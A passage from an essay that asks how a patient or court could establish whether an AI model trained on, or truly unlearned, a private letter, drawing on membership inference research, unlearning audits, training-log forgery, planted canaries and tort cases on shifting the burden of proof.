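Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a milder case in a simple curve-fitting task. Removing one data point changed the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. A different point had the largest effect on the average. They also used their method to find handwritten digits whose removal would change the spread much more than the average, and retraining confirmed this.

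Panda and colleagues describe a similar puzzle. Removing one item always raises a model's accuracy by 0.1%, while removing another raises it by 1% in one run out of ten, so the average effects are equal. The first item matters more to a developer who will retrain once, and the second to a developer who will train many models and keep the best.

For a privacy complaint, the average seems the wrong choice, because a patient has more reason to care how often training with the letter produces a model that reveals the diagnosis, compared with training without it. The parties could agree on a probability threshold for revealing the diagnosis and count the runs in each group that exceed it.

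### Should something take the letter's place?

The retraining definition of unlearning removes the letter and puts nothing in its place. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) make the same comparison in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*. They imagine a developer who collects the item, then tosses a coin to decide whether to delete it before training. They consider this realistic because a web crawler can miss a page and a filter can discard one.

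Removing the letter and replacing it measure different things. Suppose the training data includes 100 letters about a rare illness. If the developer removes one, the model may lose a little general information about the illness as well as the link between the illness and this patient. If the developer substitutes another patient's letter about the same illness, the general information stays much the same, and any remaining difference is more likely to be specific to this patient. Replacement is therefore the better comparison for a privacy complaint. When courts consider what would otherwise have happened, they usually change only the wrongful part of the conduct, which suggests that the comparison for a claim about unpaid licence fees should be with what the developer would lawfully have used instead.

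The choice hardly matters for one letter among trillions of tokens, but it can matter a lot for a large removal. If a developer removes half the data without replacing it and keeps the amount of training the same, the model will train on the other half twice. Hayes and colleagues tested this with a language model of 44 million parameters. Their attack for detecting training examples scored 0.620 after one pass through the full dataset and 0.744 after two passes through half of it, where 0.5 is chance. Removing some people's data without replacement could therefore expose everyone else's. The developer's plans would help settle which comparison to make, especially if they show a fixed amount of training and a reserve of unused documents.

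### How large a difference should count

Panda and colleagues measure influence by how easily someone could tell, from a model's results, whether it had trained on the item. Their scale, μ, is the distance between two bell curves divided by their standard deviation. In the example of the letter, μ is 0.02/0.10 = 0.2. If the developer had an even chance of using the letter, an observer who saw one result and guessed as well as possible would be right this often:

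| μ | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 54% |
| 1 | 69% |
| 2 | 84% |
| 4 | 98% |

They show that this scale suits training made up of very many similar small steps, and their algorithm estimates μ from a single run. On Llama 3.1, an eight-billion-parameter language model, the algorithm identified planted training examples that had changed the opinions in the model's output.

However, an effect can be hard to detect and still matter. Suppose the letter raises the probability that the model states the diagnosis from 0.001 to 0.002. A few training runs would be unlikely to reveal this, but if a million people asked about the patient, the model would disclose the diagnosis about 1,000 more times. Conversely, with enough runs, researchers can detect an effect too small to harm anyone. Finding no difference is weak evidence that none exists unless the experiment could have detected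 a difference of the size in dispute.

The limit should therefore depend on the harm, which makes setting it partly a policy decision. Measurements can show whether a model exceeds the limit, but the parties should agree on the limit before they see the results, or each will choose one that suits their case.

### The same parameters from different data

Suppose the developer now says it has retrained the model without the letter, and publishes the new parameters. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that parameters cannot prove this, because different datasets can lead to the same parameters.

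This happens because, at each training step, the program works out how every example in the batch would change the parameters, then applies the average. Suppose a model has one parameter, which the letter would move by 6 and another document by 2. The average is 4. Two other documents, which would move it by 3 and 5, also average 4. Someone who sees only the parameter before and after that step can't tell which pair the developer used.

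Real models have many parameters, so an exact match is much harder to find, but large batches bring the averages closer together. If σ² is the total variance of the changes that single examples would make, and b is the number of examples in a batch, then

probability that a batch's average is at least ε from the overall average ≤ σ²/(bε²).

With σ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, this limit is 10% for batches of 1,000 and 1% for batches of 10,000. Thudi and colleagues tested the idea on a small network trained on handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000 pictures, they could replace a batch containing a given picture with one that lacked it and change the resulting parameters by only about one millionth.

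Thudi and colleagues compare training to building a Lego castle with bricks borrowed from friends. When one friend asks for a brick back, the builder could leave the castle alone and hand over an identical brick from someone else. Similarly, a developer could leave a model unchanged and claim to have unlearned the letter, since training without it could have produced the same parameters. Photographs of the construction might not help, because the builder could alter a few of them. They conclude that a training log cannot prove removal by itself, and that someone has to check the procedure the developer actually ran.

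This is a strong argument against trying to prove from a model's parameters that data was absent, but it does not make every training history equally believable. A model that recites a long letter word for word is far more likely to have trained on the letter than to have arrived at the same parameters through a remarkable choice of other documents. The argument about logs is also weaker in practice. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) found that known ways of falsifying such logs leave discrepancies that a verifier can easily detect by rerunning the training steps.

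Records are therefore necessary, and they are most useful if the developer could not have rewritten them after the complaint. A developer could lodge a digital fingerprint of its dataset and of each saved version of the model with an independent body during training. Verifiable computation would provide stronger evidence. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes a system based on zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that they did a calculation correctly without revealing the data, and includes defences against two known kinds of forgery. But even a perfect proof that the developer trained on the listed documents would not show that the list contained no copies of the letter.

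### What membership inference can detect

A patient without access to records can try *membership inference*, estimating from a model's behaviour whether a document was in its training data. The leading method, the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), uses many comparison models, some trained with the document and some without. It scores how well each model predicts the document and fits a bell curve to each group's scores. It then calculates under which curve the score of the model under investigation is more likely.

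Suppose the scores average 2 with the letter and 1 without it, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the developer's model scores 2.5. That score is e^((1.5² − 0.5²)/2) = 2.7 times as likely if the model trained on the letter as if it did not. A judge who initially put the probability that it did at 50% should raise it to 73%, while one who started at 10% should raise it only to 23%.

Published results often omit this starting point. Imagine a test that detects 10% of training documents and wrongly flags 1% of others. If half of the documents tested were in the training data, 91% of those it flags really were. If only 1% were, the figure falls to 9%. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) retested LiRA on models trained with standard precautions against overfitting, assuming that at most 10% of the candidates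 were training examples. The share of LiRA's accusations that were correct often fell from nearly 100% to much less. The set of examples it flagged most confidently also varied considerably between runs, though its overall ranking was more stable. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a common way of choosing the comparison data exaggerates how exposed people are.

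The results for language models are weaker still. Although Hayes and colleagues used 128 comparison models, LiRA scored only 0.553 on their largest model, which had a billion parameters. On a model with 140 million parameters, 287 of the 1,000 texts that LiRA most strongly identified as training data were not training data. Half of the candidates in that test were training texts. An ordinary search would include a smaller share of them, so it would probably produce a larger share of false accusations. For many texts, changing the random seed could reverse the verdict.

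The test can still detect traces that ordinary prompts miss. LiRA correctly identified the other 713 texts, but Hayes and colleagues could not realistically extract any of them. Even the easiest would take about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Whether a text was in the training data and whether it can be retrieved from the model are separate questions, so a patient could win on one and lose on the other.

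Rezaei and Liu (2022) also found, in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, that these attacks often flag documents that merely resemble a training example. They imagine an investigator presenting a positive result to a judge, and a developer discrediting it by showing how often the test wrongly flags similar documents. For the news story, a positive result might show that the model had learned the story, but not that it had trained on a particular newspaper's version.

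Zhang, Das and colleagues think membership inference cannot prove that a large commercial model was trained on someone's data, because nobody outside the company can measure the false-alarm rate. Measuring it would require retraining the model many times without the item in question. Testing the model on other documents that were not in its training data does not give a reliable substitute. Suppose the item is a letter, and half of all models trained without it would still predict it well, but none would predict any other unseen letter well. A test that treats a good prediction as proof of training would have a false-alarm rate of 50% for this letter, but the rate would appear to be zero if the test were tried on the other letters.

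### Evidence planted in advance

Zhang, Das and colleagues recommend evidence whose false-alarm rate does not depend on retraining. A publisher could add a random nine-digit number to each article before putting it online. Later, someone ranks all the possible numbers by how well the model predicts them in that article. If the model never trained on the number, its position is a matter of luck:

chance that the true number ranks among the top k ≤ k/1,000,000,000.

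If the publisher's number ranks in the top 1,000, the chance of a false alarm is at most one in a million, provided the publisher chose the number at random and the choice could not have affected the model in any other way. A watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the text) can serve the same purpose, as can extracting a long passage that no model would plausibly produce by chance.

Most patients will not have planted a marker, but a letter might contain a randomly assigned reference number that serves as one. If the number still ranked near the top after the developer claimed to have removed the letter, the claim would be very hard to believe. A middling rank would prove little, since the model might have lost the number but kept the diagnosis. A high rank also would not show whether the model learned the number from the letter or from a copy.

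### Auditing a procedure and testing a feature

An auditor with access to the developer's software can test the removal method instead of the finished model. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, start with several batches of data and choose half at random. They train a model on the chosen half and the retain set, then use the developer's method to unlearn the chosen half. They then try to tell from the resulting model which batches it had trained on, and if the removal worked perfectly, they could do no better than chance.

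Their results convert into a lower limit on ε, the number in a removal certificate. In the simplest version, with two batches, an auditor who picked the right one 90% of the time over very many runs would show that e^(2ε) is at least 9, so ε is at least 1.1. A developer who had promised ε = 0.1 would have broken that promise. In tests on small images and Shakespeare's text, methods with a mathematical proof gave very low limits, consistent with their guarantees. Methods without a proof, including gradient ascent, often gave limits above 50 or 60. A certificate with ε = 50 would be worthless because it would allow the odds to change by a factor of more than a billion trillion.

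Such an audit can refute a claim of removal but cannot prove one, because a better auditor might detect remaining influence that the first missed. The audit requires many rounds of training and unlearning, which makes it infeasible for the largest language models. It also tests only the unlearning method, so someone would still have to check that the developer used that method on the patient's letter.

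Other tests need only a model's predictions. *CAFÉ* (Mazhar and Galhotra, 2025) tests whether a feature, such as a loan applicant's location, still affects a model that is supposed to ignore it. The paper's example is a lender that stops using location but keeps using commuting distance. Changing only an applicant's location has no effect on the prediction, so a test that did just that would pass the model. CAFÉ changes the location, works out how the commuting distance would change as a result, and checks whether the prediction changes. Whoever sets the policy decides how much change is acceptable.

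On two standard benchmarks, CAFÉ ranked models by remaining influence with a pairwise accuracy of 92% to 93%, compared with at most 71% for existing checks. Pairwise accuracy does not measure false alarms, but on real census data CAFÉ flagged every model that still used the feature and none of the clean ones. CAFÉ requires someone to know which features affect which others, although wrongly adding a connection tended to cause false alarms rather than hide failures. Its main limitation for the patient is that it tests what a model does with information a user enters now, so it cannot show whether a letter was in the training data.

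### When a claimant cannot know who did the harm

Courts normally make the claimant prove causation, but they have relaxed this rule for some claimants who could not do so. In Summers v Tice (1948), two hunters carelessly fired shotguns towards Charles Summers at about the same time, and a pellet hit him in the eye. The pellet was equally likely to have come from either gun, so he could not show that either hunter had probably fired it. The Supreme Court of California required each hunter to prove that the pellet was not his. Neither could, so the court held both liable for the whole injury.

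In Sindell v Abbott Laboratories (1980), the same court considered DES, a drug that many companies had sold to prevent miscarriage. Judith Sindell blamed it for a tumour she developed years after her mother had taken it, but she could not identify the company that had made her mother's pills. The court allowed her to sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay a share of her damages equal to its share of the market, unless it proved that it could not have made the pills.

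Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services (2002) concerned workers who developed mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, after successive employers had carelessly exposed them to asbestos. Medical science could not show whose asbestos had caused the disease. The House of Lords held that it was enough for each employer to have materially increased the risk. In Barker v Corus (2006), it decided that such an employer should pay only in proportion to the risk it had created. Parliament reversed that for mesothelioma within months, so each responsible employer is again liable for the full amount.

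These cases differ from the merging fires. *From Cause-in-Fact to Legally Relevant Cause through Argumentation* (Pisano, Prakken and Sartor, 2026) presents Fairchild as a case of overdetermination. In its formal model, exposure at any two of three companies was enough to cause the harm, so each exposure passes the NESS test. But the judges' difficulty was not knowing which exposure had done the harm. NESS can identify the causes in an overdetermined case when the facts are known, but it cannot supply missing facts.

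### Is the patient in the same position?

A patient who cannot see the training data has the same practical problem as Summers, but a weaker claim to have the burden of proof shifted to the defendant. Summers had proved that one of two careless people shot him, and his case does not help a claimant whose injury may have had an innocent cause. The patient may not be able to prove that the developer used the letter at all. The model could have inferred the diagnosis from public information or guessed it, and either explanation may be innocent.

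The approach in Sindell would fit better if several developers had unlawfully trained on the letter. Suppose an employer learns the diagnosis from a chatbot, but nobody can establish which of five companies' chatbots it was. If the patient lost $100,000, a company with 40% of the users would pay $40,000. The number of users is a crude measure, though, because one chatbot may be far more likely than another to reveal the diagnosis.

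An older case, Ybarra v Spangard (1944), is closer to the patient's situation. A man woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. He had been unconscious and could not say who had hurt him, so the Supreme Court of California required the doctors and nurses, who had the information, to explain what had happened. A developer likewise has the dataset, the training logs and the means to repeat the training, whereas the hunters in Summers knew little more than their victim.

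Ybarra had an injury that was hard to explain innocently. A patient should probably have to offer something comparable, such as evidence that the model gives their diagnosis much more readily than those of similar patients. A membership test that raised the probability from 10% to 23% would not be enough under the ordinary civil standard. A system of proportional liability could award 23% of the loss, but it would make many developers pay for letters they never used. Courts have mostly confined such awards to special situations like Sindell's.

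### The developer's reply

A developer can object to shifting the burden of proof. If nobody can prove from a model's parameters that a letter is absent, a developer who must prove it will always lose, and anyone could demand money over a document that no developer had ever seen. Retraining to answer each complaint would cost too much, and Bogen and colleagues note that even if a developer grouped many erasure requests into each retraining run, it might still have to retrain the same model many times. Opening the dataset to every claimant would also expose other people's letters.

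These are good objections to making a developer prove that a letter had no influence, but much weaker ones to making it keep records and search them. A developer can search a dataset for one letter and its close copies without retraining a model, and an independent examiner could do the search confidentially. The GDPR, the European data protection law, already imposes a related duty by requiring organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply with its principles.

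The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, goes further for defective products, including software. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and presume the product was defective if the company refuses. It can also presume causation if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a causal link is likely. The directive covers injuries, including medically recognised psychological harm, but not loss of privacy alone.

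A similar division would be reasonable for training data. The patient would produce some sign that the model had learned from the letter, and the developer would then have to search its records. If the search found the letter, the parties could argue about its influence using retraining or an audit. If a reliable search found neither the letter nor a copy, the claim about training would fail, although the patient might still object to what the model reveals. If the developer had kept no records, or destroyed them after the complaint, the court could presume that it had used the letter.

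The developer should still have to prove some arguments. Suppose it admits using the letter unlawfully but says the model would have learned the diagnosis from lawful sources anyway. Wright calls this the no-worse-off defence, and Pisano and colleagues treat it as an exception, so the claim stands unless someone proves the defence. To do so, the developer would have to identify those sources in its records and show that they were enough by retraining the model without the letter and its unlawful copies.
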